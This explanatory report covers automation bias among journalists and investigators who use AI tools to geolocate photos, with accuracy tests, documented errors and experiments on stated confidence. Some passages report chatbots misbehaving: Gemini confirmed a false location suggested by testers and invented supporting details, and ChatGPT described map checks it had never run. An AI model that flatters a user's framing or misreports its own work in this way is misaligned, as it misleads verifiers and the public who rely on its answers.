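# Automation Bias When Journalists and Investigators Use AI to Locate Photos

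## How photos are located, and what automation bias means

Geolocation means using what a photo or video shows to work out where it was taken. Journalists, fact-checkers and open-source investigators (people who build cases from publicly available material) do it when a picture of a protest or a killing circulates with a claim about its location. These verifiers must establish where the camera stood before they publish.

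Since about 2025, verifiers have been able to get a suggested location for most outdoor photos from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output too much weight and contrary evidence too little. No controlled study seems to have measured how working journalists use AI-suggested locations. Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from other groups and tasks, such as students in a flight simulator or radiologists reading scans, and how well it applies to locating photos is a matter of judgement.

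### From clues to a match

A verifier starts with whatever came with the image, which sometimes includes GPS coordinates in the metadata, the text information that a camera stores in the file. The investigators' guide *Exposing the Invisible* warns against relying on metadata alone, because people can easily manipulate it. Usually there is no metadata. Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues built a crowdsourcing tool for geolocation and watched 11 experts use it. *GroundTruth* (2019), their paper on the work, notes that most social media platforms strip metadata from uploads. The verifier then has to work from what the picture shows, such as road signs, business names, phone numbers, buildings and landforms.

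These clues narrow a photo's location to a region. A Georgia Tech profile describes the method of Casapu, a planning student and world champion at GeoGuessr, an online game in which players place Google Street View images on a map. He first identifies the country from infrastructure such as roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country, and then looks at vegetation and architecture. In one photo of a road, flat, wide signposts pointed him to Spain rather than Portugal, and he correctly settled on Galicia. Naming the region is enough to score well in the game, but someone verifying the photo would still need to find the road.

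The next step is to list candidate places. Bellingcat (2023), the open-source investigation group, published a tool that searches OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers, for places where chosen features occur together. The user then opens each result in Street View. In Bellingcat's worked example, the fountain was dry in Street View and the corner shop had a different name, but the intersection was clearly the same. Choosing the features takes some guesswork, because a tree in the photo may not be on the map.

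The verifier then confirms or rejects the candidate location by comparing fixed features with satellite or street-level images of the place. *Building expertise through UGC verification*, a chapter of the *Verification Handbook* (UGC is user-generated content), describes a video from the Libyan town of Tiji. Satellite imagery showed one major road through the town and one mosque on that road. The investigator compared the positions of the minaret, the dome and a nearby wall, found that they fitted, and then checked other details in the rest of the video. In another case, Cameroon's government had dismissed a video of an execution as fake. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), a BBC Africa Eye team first matched the mountain ridge in the background, then a kink in the path and the buildings beside it.

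Verifiers look for features that stay the same, because crops, colours and shopfronts change. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* recounts a 19-month search for the place where a video from July 2014 was filmed. The landscape was hard to recognise in Google Maps because the map stitches together pictures from different dates, but Google Earth's historical imagery let the searchers view one date at a time. Another provider may have street-level pictures where Google has none. First Draft's *Knowing where to look* points to Yandex Maps for Minsk.

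In real searches, investigators return to earlier steps. Venkatagiri and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined photo that someone has posted as a violent protest in Germany. The expert starts from that location, which is wrong. The road signs and architecture suggest Austria instead. A reverse image search (which starts from an image and returns web pages with the same or similar images) links a logo on one building to a business with offices in three Austrian cities. The expert sketches the scene as seen from above, compares the sketch with satellite imagery of each city in turn, and finds the building after four hours.

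### Where an AI suggestion enters

An AI location suggestion is a place name, a set of coordinates or a list of candidate places that an AI tool gives for an image. It can arrive at any stage, but it typically combines the first three into one answer. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that most of the models it tested seemed to describe the picture in words, build search queries from those descriptions, and refine the queries until they reached an answer. The verifier therefore receives a suggestion after the tool has already narrowed the possibilities, and still has to match the photo to the place.

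In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested models for Bellingcat and explained why people still do that last stage. Some models were very good at finding a photo's general area, but none came close to perfect at finding the exact spot.

AI tools suggest locations in several forms. Postma and Ramalho asked each model for a single set of coordinates and mostly got one, though models refused to answer for a few photos. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by the fact-checkers of the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), describes several tools that return much more. An open-source tool called Geo-sleuth ranks candidate places and produces a report with coordinates, an error radius, supporting images and a confidence rating. General chatbots add written reasons. For a seaside photo from Chile, ChatGPT picked out the pier and then found a 2023 government decree that mentions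 a pier and a waterfront walkway at Bahía Porvenir. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong moist winds cross mountains.

Reasons like these look like evidence and sometimes are, but 澎湃新闻 also found that models described map tools they may not have been able to use fully. ChatGPT's output after the test stated that it had never run a terrain match in Google Earth. The fact-checkers add that when the candidate location is wrong, further searching easily turns up material that seems to support it. A verifier therefore needs an independent check, which tests the location with evidence that does not come from the suggestion or its stated reasons. Comparing the shoreline with satellite imagery would be such a check, unlike rereading the Chilean decree.

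### What automation bias means

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. Airlines and regulators had automated cockpits to reduce human error, and in the 1990s psychologists working with NASA began to ask whether the automation was producing errors of its own. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on one such research programme, raises the same question about nuclear power plants, where operators watch instruments alongside automated aids. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition from Skitka's collaborator Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means they rely on the machine's answer instead of looking carefully themselves.

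Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is accepting a wrong suggestion. One photo in the test by 澎湃新闻 showed a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a clear bus-stop sign. The fact-checkers had rated it the easiest of the ten, but Gemini placed it in Japan. A verifier who published "Japan" would have made a commission error despite the visible evidence against that location. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not point it out. For example, a tool might list five candidate towns, none of them correct, and the verifier might miss the right town by checking only those five.

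Skitka's report distinguishes two ways people make commission errors. They may never look at the other evidence, or they may look and then discount it. A remedy that helps a verifier who never opens the satellite view may not help one who sees that the road bends the wrong way and explains it away.

Anchoring happens when someone's final judgement stays too close to the first value or place they were shown or thought of. Suppose the verifier sees that the Los Angeles photo does not fit the suggested Japanese city, and spends the afternoon trying other Japanese cities. They have rejected the suggestion, but it still influences where they search. A caption or the verifier's own first hunch can also cause anchoring. For example, someone who first guessed Germany might keep searching German cities after noticing Austrian road signs.

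Over-reliance means following wrong suggestions, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. The vocabulary for measuring them goes back to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley, which distinguished the use of automation from its misuse and disuse, as the medical review *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recounts. The misuse rate is the share of wrong suggestions that a person follows, and the disuse rate is the share of right suggestions that they reject. Suppose a verifier gets suggestions for 20 photos, 15 right and 5 wrong. If they follow 2 of the wrong ones and reject 3 of the right ones, their misuse rate is 40% and their disuse rate is 20%. Both rates are necessary because a verifier who rejected every suggestion would have a misuse rate of 0% but get no benefit from the tool. Medical writers call the habit of rejecting good automated advice algorithm aversion. *The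 Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* links it to tools that seem opaque and to users who feel they have lost their autonomy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), an international review of research on AI risks, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy because it discourages people from reasoning and verifying for themselves. The report cites evidence from older, non-AI systems in aviation and task monitoring, and from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It concludes that the size and persistence of the effect seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra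 effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The report lists possible remedies, including accurate expectations of the system and slow, deliberate thinking, which can counteract anchoring on the first suggestion. It warns that researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice. The passage does not discuss journalists or geolocation.

### When accepting a suggestion is bias

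To show automation bias, a researcher has to show that people did worse on some cases because of the tool's suggestion, when better evidence was available. Accepting a suggestion is not bias in itself. If a tool is right more often than the verifier, following it will usually improve the result, and an occasional mistake may just be bad luck.

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 undergraduates performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (about 41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (about 3%). The aid was the only planned difference between the groups.

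Commission errors are harder to compare between the groups. On six other events the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, or about 65%. The other group received no prompts, so this figure has no direct counterpart there, and Skitka treats it as a descriptive baseline. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, so an aid can improve the average while causing new errors. The students also didn't trust the aid blindly, since on average they estimated its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%.

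These participants were students, but Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) also describes trials in which professional pilots received a false engine-fire message in a simulator. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, even though they had been reminded of five other indicators of fire and said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. In radiology, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. This difference combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and separating the two would require readings of the same mammograms without suggestions.

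An equivalent experiment for geolocation would give two groups of verifiers the same photos, show AI suggestions to only one group, and make some of the suggestions wrong. The unassisted group would provide a rough baseline for commission errors, because verifiers without the tool can still name the same wrong place. Suppose 50% of the assisted group put a photo in the wrong city that the tool suggested, and 20% of the unassisted group chose that city because the photo looks like it. The suggestion would then account for about 30 percentage points, and the photo's resemblance to that city would account for the other 20.

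### Measuring the pull

Psychologists who study advice measure its influence in a simple way. A person gives a first estimate, sees someone else's, and gives a final one. The weight of advice is how far the person moved, as a share of how far they could have moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{suggestion} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose a reporter estimates a crowd at 2,000, sees a suggestion of 6,000 and settles on 3,000. The reporter moved 1,000 of the 4,000 separating the first estimate from the suggestion, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the reporter kept the first estimate, and 1 means the reporter adopted the suggestion.

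People generally follow advice less than they should. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that respondents gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites a meta-analysis that puts the average weight given to advice at 0.39. When both parties are equally accurate, weighting the two estimates equally, at 0.5 each, usually gives the best result. Giving advice some weight is therefore not in itself a sign of bias, and giving it little weight can be a mistake. However, this research mostly concerns numerical estimates, and averaging is less useful for locations because the midpoint between two candidate towns may be in neither.

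A version for places replaces differences with distances:

$$\text{weight of advice} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance(final, suggestion)}}{\text{distance(first, suggestion)}}$$

If a verifier's first guess is 400 km from the suggestion and the final answer is 100 km from it, the weight is 1 − 100/400 = 0.75, meaning the verifier has closed three quarters of the distance.

That number doesn't show whether the suggestion was right. A weight of 0.75 is good if the suggestion was right and bad if it was wrong, so any study has to report the two cases separately. The number also doesn't show direction, since the final answer could be 100 km from the suggestion in any direction. A verifier who ignored the tool and found the place through a shop sign would get the same 0.75 as one who drifted toward the tool's answer. Someone who moved 800 km in a straight line, past the suggestion, would score 0, the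 same as if they had not moved.

The scale is also unreliable when the first guess is close to the suggestion. If the first guess is 2 km from the suggestion, a final answer 10 km from it gives −4, and if the first guess and the suggestion coincide, the value is undefined. Schultze et al. (2015) report that even when people estimate plain numbers, the weight they give to advice changes with its distance from their first estimate. Weights from easy and hard photos are therefore not directly comparable. Averages can also mislead, because a group mean of 0.5 may come from half the verifiers fully adopting the suggestion and the other half ignoring it.

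The biggest problem for newsrooms is that both formulas need the verifier's answer from before they saw the AI's suggestion. If a verifier opens the chatbot before forming a view, the only way to measure the suggestion's effect is to compare them with someone who never saw it. Neither formula detects when a verifier keeps the same location but stops checking an hour earlier because the tool gave the same answer.

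## What verifiers get from AI location tools and what they report

Tests from autumn 2026 show that the best AI models find the right area for a photo more often than the exact spot. Those tests measured the tools alone. The evidence on what happens when working journalists use an AI suggestion so far consists of their own accounts and a few documented errors, nearly all of which misled the public rather than a professional.

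### How often the suggestions are right

Bellingcat's October 2026 test is the closest to a verifier's work. Postma and Ramalho gave each model 52 photos that had never appeared online, so no tool could find a published copy. They chose harder photos than in Bellingcat's earlier rounds. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 (19%) within 1 km of the true location, and the top models placed more than half within 25 km.

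Bellingcat scored the answers in two ways. The first was the points system of the game GeoGuessr, which gives an answer 200 km from the true location many more points than one 2,000 km away, but gives almost the same points for errors of 500 m and 5 km. That suits a game, but for a verifier 500 m might mean a few streets to search and 5 km the wrong side of a city. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards every tenfold cut in distance equally, so getting from 5 km to 500 m earns as much as getting from 500 km to 50 km.

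They concluded that some models could narrow down a location faster than a human under specific conditions, but that accurate and trustworthy geolocation still needed people because every model made mistakes. The tools also rarely declined to answer, even on hard photos. Of the 52 photos, the geolocation service GeoSeer refused four and Mistral's model refused one. A verifier will therefore nearly always get a location from these tools, whether or not the photo contains enough evidence to support one.

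*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), from the model developer Anthropic, reports a much larger test, which used 6,000 geotagged photos from across the continents, taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The company was studying how people might misuse its models for surveillance. It removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups, and gave the models no metadata, search engine or other tools. The median error below is the distance from the true location that half of a model's answers fell within.

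| Model | Median error | Answers within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

A model's median error is a poor guide to how often it finds the exact spot. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 gets within 1 km about 1.7 times as often. Mythos Preview's median error is about a tenth of Kimi K3's, yet it gets within 1 km only 1.4 times as often, so most of its advantage is in finding the right region.

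Anthropic describes its best models as approaching superhuman ability at geolocating outdoor photos. It bases this on data from 458 GeoGuessr matches, in which the top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km. Those players could pan and move through Street View scenes, and no human attempted the Flickr photos. The comparison suggests that the models guess better than the best players, but it doesn't include verifiers with satellite imagery and several hours to work.

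The Flickr photos had also been public for years, so some of them could have been in the models' training data. Anthropic tested the models on a separate set of images from after their training cutoff and got a similar spread of results. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that researchers rarely evaluate these models on images that appear in no public dataset.

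The smallest of the autumn tests produced the best figures. In November 2026, 澎湃新闻 selected ten photos from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country, removed the coordinates and gave the photos to six tools. The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and Geo-sleuth 0.63 km. Both placed six photos within 1 km but missed three by more than 25 km.

DeepSeek and Gemini each placed half the photos within 25 km, but their medians were 420 km and 259 km. With ten photos, the median is halfway between the fifth-best and sixth-best answers. DeepSeek's five best answers were within 25 km, so the other five must all have been more than 800 km off, too far to be useful.

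The fact-checkers warn that chance could have affected their results a lot, since they used only ten photos and a single run. Their most useful finding for verifiers may be that the photos they expected to be easiest weren't always the easiest for the tools. Before the test, they ranked the photos from 1 (easiest) to 10. All six tools placed a Spanish photo ranked 5 within 1 km, while the photo ranked 1, the Los Angeles street that Gemini put in Japan, came only seventh on the tools' combined score. If that pattern holds more widely, verifiers can't rely on how easy a photo looks to them when deciding which suggestions to check.

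Given these figures, how much a verifier can rely on a tool depends on what they need to establish. Suppose a verifier runs 100 photos like Anthropic's through its best model and needs each location to within 1 km. About 76 of the suggestions will be too far off. If the verifier follows one in ten of those, a misuse rate of 10%, about eight wrong locations will get through. A verifier who only needs to know which country to search would start with far fewer wrong suggestions, so fewer would get through at the same misuse rate.

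### Why near misses happen and are hard to see

Clues that identify a region recur throughout it. The GeoGuessr champion Casapu recognized Spain from its signposts, but they stand all over the country, so they can't identify a particular road. Finding the exact spot requires something unique, such as a readable shop sign or an unusual roofline, and usually a reference picture to compare it with. A model relying on its training data may have neither for an ordinary street that few people have photographed.

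Even a readable name can mislead, because different places can share it. One of Anthropic's examples is a photo of a pub in Cape Town called the Stag's Head. Mythos 5 identified the right city, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5, after some confused reasoning, answered Melbourne.

Those answers were a continent away, but the error was much smaller for a beach photo in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of Bellingcat's August 2025 results. The photo showed a hotel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models correctly identified the Netherlands, but many of them placed the photo in Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel. Scheveningen is less than 20 km down the coast, so a test that accepts answers within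 25 km would count this as a success, even though a newspaper that printed it would have named the wrong town.

The Scheveningen suggestion fits all the obvious clues, since the town has a Dutch beach, seafront hotels and a Ferris wheel. The error shows only in the wheel's position, which is on a pier in Scheveningen but among dunes in the photo. Anyone who can read the bus-stop sign in the Los Angeles photo, however, will doubt that the street is in Japan. These examples suggest that near misses are harder to catch than distant ones, but no experiment seems to have measured how often verifiers catch each kind.

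The size of the search area matters too. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometres, which a person can search street by street in satellite imagery. A radius of 25 km covers almost 2,000 square kilometres, more than Greater London. A suggestion 20 km off still saves the verifier from searching the rest of the world, provided they treat it as the middle of a search area and keep looking when the first street doesn't match.

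### The 2025 tests

The accuracy of AI location tools has changed unevenly, so older results are a poor guide to current performance. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests using 25 of its own holiday photos, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high model did best. Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, beat most of the other models. When Bellingcat repeated the test in August with 20 of the photos, Google's AI Mode came first, GIJN reports. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high. For one photo of a city street, o4-mini-high had named the correct street, but GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. OpenAI had by then withdrawn the older model, so a verifier who had learned to trust ChatGPT over months of use would have been wrong to keep trusting it after the update, although the product's name was the same.

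The Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a different kind of test that year, which Columbia Journalism Review published. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten photos by agency photojournalists and asked for the location, date and photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers (5%) had all three right. The chatbots did best on location, followed by date and then photographer, so the 5% mostly reflects how hard it was to get all three right and is lower than their accuracy on location alone.

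The Tow Center also traced how some errors arose. A photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia showed a car with a European number plate and a person in a "Venice Beach" T-shirt. Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave the shirt too much weight and narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. It chose Italy because the other clues looked European. Once a model got the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

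### What practitioners report

Investigators who use these tools mostly describe them as a faster way of doing familiar work. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one (quoted in Willison, 2025). It was "just the same job done quicker", in his view, and the user still has to check the result. Postma told Columbia Journalism Review that the models help with details such as vegetation or building styles that an investigator might not recognise at once. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, treats a model's reasoning as a first draft, valuable if it contains a place or clue that someone can verify. All three describe a habit of checking, though they and their colleagues may not keep to it consistently on a busy day.

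Others worry about how the tools handle fake images. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* (OSINT is open-source intelligence), three staff members of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video, describe testing this. They generated a fake security-camera video labelled as the Gaza border and gave it to ChatGPT, which named two real crossings, Erez and Kerem Shalom, as possible locations and did not flag the footage as artificial. This is a harder problem than naming the wrong town, because the video has no true location. A verifier could spend hours comparing it with both crossings.

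In another WITNESS trial, Gemini correctly identified a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral. The testers then told Gemini they had read that the photo came from the Los Angeles fires and asked it to confirm this. Gemini agreed and added invented details. This matters for automation bias because verifiers usually see a photo with a claim about its location. If they include the claim in their question, the chatbot may repeat it, and they may then count the caption and the chatbot as two agreeing sources. These are single demonstrations, and the testers note that results changed when they repeated some tests later, so the trials show that this can happen but not how often.

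*The OSINT prompt for AI-powered image geolocation*, a tutorial from the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, gives journalists a long prompt for locating images. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert analyst, list the visual clues, reason from them step by step, and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. The model should give coordinates only when its confidence is high. In the tutorial's example, Gemini analyzed a screenshot of a protest in Tel Aviv. It placed the scene in Hostages Square with high confidence, and a check on Google Maps confirmed the location.

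That example is weak evidence of what the model can do. The words "Tel Aviv Museum of" were visible on a building, and the journalist typed them into the prompt. According to the tutorial, an ordinary Google search for the text might have been enough. The model's confidence rating may also be unreliable, since Columbia Journalism Review found that the chatbots it tested did not signal their confidence reliably. A tidy chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee much either. In *GeoRC* (2026), a benchmark of geolocation reasoning, leading models matched human experts at naming the place but not at giving reasons that someone could audit.

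It is unclear how many journalists use AI to locate photos. The Baltic disinformation research centre BECID surveyed journalists on 18–20 May 2026. According to its *AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists* (2026), respondents mainly used AI to analyse documents, transcribe, translate and edit. BECID reports geolocation as a use of open-source tools such as Google Earth and reverse image search, and as something respondents wanted more training in. They described AI as an assistant and not a replacement for their judgement. BECID doesn't give the number of respondents, so the survey can't show how common these habits are.

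In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption Among Bangladeshi Journalists* (2025), journalists worried that depending on AI would make their brains "lazy" or "dull", though this did little to slow their adoption of it. They were talking about AI in general, including its use for writing, not about locating photos.

The most alarming account is *The slow collapse of critical thinking in OSINT due to AI* (Dekens, 2026), a post on the company blog of ShadowDragon, which sells tools to open-source investigators. Dekens reports watching analysts hand more and more of their thinking to chatbots, starting with summaries and translations. Dekens writes that they used to open a blurry image in several tools, look for metadata and run repeated reverse searches, but now they paste it into a chatbot, read the suggested location and move on.

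One scenario in Dekens's essay is a clear example of automation bias. An analyst asks Gemini about a protest photo and accepts its answer, "Paris, near Place de la République", although the signs and number plates are Belgian. The heading calls the scenarios real-world, but Dekens then describes them as "plausible daily failures" and gives no name, date or publication for any of them, so this one is best read as an invented illustration. For data, the essay relies on a survey of 319 knowledge workers that did not study open-source investigators. In that survey, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking.

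This testimony is good evidence of how people use the tools, what they worry about and which errors they noticed. It can't give a misuse rate, because that requires counting every wrong suggestion a verifier received, including those they accepted and never found to be wrong. It also doesn't show what the same verifier would have concluded without the tool. People can be sincerely mistaken about their own reliance, as the pilots who acted on the false engine-fire message were, so a verifier who says "I always check" could be wrong too.

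*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed 74 academic and other publications. Most dealt with collecting and analysing information, and verification remained underexplored.

### Documented cases of people being misled

Nearly all the documented cases involve social media users who asked a chatbot, often Grok, which answers publicly on X, about a news picture. In March 2026 someone posted a video of a large fire near Glasgow Central Station with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. When asked about the video, Grok said it showed firefighters at a building in Tel Aviv. Full Fact exposed the error by matching the clip to a video from the publisher Vyro Media that the BBC had also used (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026). Anyone who looked for other footage of the fire could have made the same comparison.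 Grok's answer repeated the false caption, much as Gemini's had with the Kyiv photo, though nobody has shown that the caption caused the error.

An August 2025 AFP report, carried by Al-Monitor (2025), described a similar error. Grok misidentified a photo of a starving child in Gaza as coming from Yemen. Internet users trusted the chatbot over the French newspaper *Libération*, which had published the photo and had the location right, and accused the paper of manipulation. Grok also placed a second Gaza photo, of Mariam Dawwas, in Yemen. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed that photo in Yemen when AFP tested it. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore not an independent check, because both can make the same mistake.

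The same month, social media users claimed that a front-page photo of a girl pleading for food in Gaza really showed refugees in Iraq or Syria in 2014. In *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, Dirga (2025) traced the claim to Grok's answers. Associated Press photographer Abdel Kareem Hana took the picture, so the agency's record of it would have settled the question. In November, rdnewsNOW's *Fact File* (2025) reported that Grok had wrongly identified Toronto as the location of a 2021 video, which showed an altercation involving hospital workers in Russia.

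Chatbots also misplaced images from the war that began in Iran in February 2026. BOOM (2026) reported that when an X user asked Grok for the precise time and place of a viral video, it gave three different locations, in Iran, Pakistan and Kabul. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini and Grok reportedly attributed an authentic photo of graves dug for victims of the school strike in Minab to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia. Researchers later verified the real location.

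In these cases, a fact-checker or researcher found the error by going back to the original footage, the photographer or the place itself. Publishing a correction doesn't necessarily fix the tools. When Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims it had come across, more than one returned misinformation even after the fact-checkers had published their findings.

The public cases show that people accept wrong locations from chatbots and act on them. But many of these users had no training, and some may have wanted the answer they got, so the cases don't show that professionals would do the same. AFP's account of the *Libération* case comes closest to showing an effect, because it attributes the accusations directly to Grok's error.

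The one detailed professional case, described in Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025), is a near miss that the verifier caught. A post on X had claimed that a video of a crowd of women in niqabs was filmed in London. A reverse image search led to a TikTok copy tagged with an Islamic boarding school in Temboro, on the Indonesian island of Java. To get a firmer match, the fact-checkers found a compilation of similar clips with clearer buildings, gave ChatGPT stills from it and the name of the school, and asked for coordinates.

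The coordinates led to a spot outside the gates of the school's dormitories, which in Street View matched another clip in the compilation. The video the fact-checkers were checking didn't fit that spot or anywhere close by. They went back to the video's features: a wall with an angled entrance, a line of trees, a fairly straight street and a tiled building with green lintels. They compared these with satellite imagery, found the right street on the east side of the campus, confirmed it in Street View and published the correct location.

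The fact-checkers could easily have made a commission error here. ChatGPT's suggestion was in the right town, agreed with what they already believed, and had passed one visual comparison. If they had stopped there, they would still have refuted the London caption, but with the wrong street as proof. They avoided the error by comparing the location with the video itself, not just with the stills they had given ChatGPT.

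The case shows less about AI geolocation than its headline suggests. Pixel Envy's *'How A.I. Helped Locate a Viral Video's True Origin'*, a critique of the account, points out that the school's name was already known and that searching for it in Google Maps would have accomplished as much as ChatGPT. People found the town through reverse image search and the street by comparing features.

No newsroom or investigator seems to have publicly acknowledged publishing a wrong location because an AI tool suggested it. Other newsroom mistakes involving AI have become public, and Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of them in *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication Press Gazette. The Reuters Institute article mentions major international outlets that validated AI-fabricated footage of an Israeli strike on Evin Prison in Iran, but it doesn't attribute their mistake to a location suggested by a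 chatbot.

The lack of known cases could mean that professionals catch these errors, that few of them use the tools for this work yet, or that the errors stay hidden. If a story names a neighbouring town instead of the right one, the error will stand until somebody else locates the picture more precisely, and even then the correction may not mention that an AI tool gave the first answer.

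## What experiments show when people are given a suggested location

Experiments can show how a suggestion changes someone's mind in a way that documented errors cannot, because researchers can record what people think before and after they see it. In the experiment closest to geolocation, members of the public had to say which of three cities a photo showed. Professional investigators have taken part in a study of real geolocation, but the suggestions they received came from a crowd of paid strangers, not from AI. The most useful recent measurements of how AI suggestions affect professionals come from pathologists, who examine tissue for disease.

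### Overstated confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments, each with 126 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants looked at a photo and chose whether it showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI assistant's answer, with its confidence as a percentage, and chose again. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right on 70% of the photos. People without help averaged 65.1% on the same photos, so the assistant was only slightly more accurate.

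The researchers set the assistant's average stated confidence at 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, while its accuracy was 70%. Everyone did ten practice photos and then 30 that counted. In experiment 1, nobody learned which answers were right. In experiment 2, participants read before the practice round whether the assistant's confidence was too low, accurate or too high. They also learned after each practice photo whether their final answer was right, and at the end how accurate the assistant had been. They got no feedback on the 30 photos that counted.

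| Experiment | Average stated confidence | Switched to AI's wrong answer | Switched to AI's right answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 60% (too low) | 29.6% | 16.7% | 6.5 points |
| 1 (no feedback) | 70% (accurate) | 28.2% | 27.0% | 11.9 points |
| 1 (no feedback) | 80% (too high) | 41.3% | 26.8% | 7.2 points |
| 2 (feedback and disclosure) | 60% (too low) | 32.1% | 19.7% | 7.0 points |
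| 2 (feedback and disclosure) | 70% (accurate) | 29.1% | 27.3% | 12.5 points |
| 2 (feedback and disclosure) | 80% (too high) | 31.6% | 19.6% | 8.0 points |

The column for wrong answers shows the misuse rate, which Li and colleagues define as the percentage of tasks in which a person switched to the AI's incorrect answer. They don't state which tasks they counted, but they can't have counted all 30 photos, because the assistant was wrong on only 30% of them and the rate reached 41.3%. The other results are consistent with counting only the photos with wrong suggestions, and the example below assumes this. Because the rate covers only switches, it leaves out errors where someone had already chosen Chicago and the assistant wrongly agreed, although the agreement may have removed a useful doubt.

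Suppose people look at 100 photos and get wrong suggestions for 30 of them. At the rates from experiment 1, they would switch to the wrong city about 8 times if the stated confidence was accurate and about 12 times if it was ten points too high. On the other 70 photos, they would switch to the right city about 19 times in either case.

Nineteen corrections should have raised accuracy by 19 points, but it rose by only about 12 when the confidence was accurate, so people must also have replaced about 7 right answers with wrong ones. When the confidence was overstated, they replaced 11 or 12.

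All the groups still did better with the assistant than without it. If the group with accurate confidence figures began at the usual 65%, it finished at about 77%, ahead of both unaided people and the assistant alone. People therefore used their own judgment as well as the assistant's answers, and they combined the two fairly well when the confidence figures were accurate.

Only 26% of the people who saw overstated confidence recognised it as overstated, and most thought it was about right. They could compare it only with their own guesses, and verifiers are often in the same position. If a chatbot gives a location with high confidence and nobody ever establishes the true one, the verifier can't learn whether the confidence was justified.

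### Telling people about it

In experiment 2, 74% of the people who saw overstated confidence recognised it. They also switched to wrong answers less often, 31.6% of the time compared with 41.3% in experiment 1. But they became less willing to accept right answers, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not reliably different from the 7.2 points in experiment 1.

Li and colleagues report the change as a rise in the disuse rate from 73% to 80%. This rate overstates how often people rejected right suggestions, because it includes every right suggestion that didn't lead to a switch, even when the person had already named the right city. If people's first answers to these photos were right 65% of the time, the share of right suggestions they rejected rose from about 8% to about 15%.

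Questionnaire responses suggest a reason. Participants' trust in the assistant's answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although its accuracy had not changed. They seem to have discounted the answers as well as the inflated confidence figures, when only the figures deserved it. Staff in a newsroom that only warns them that chatbots are overconfident might likewise accept fewer wrong locations but reject more correct ones.

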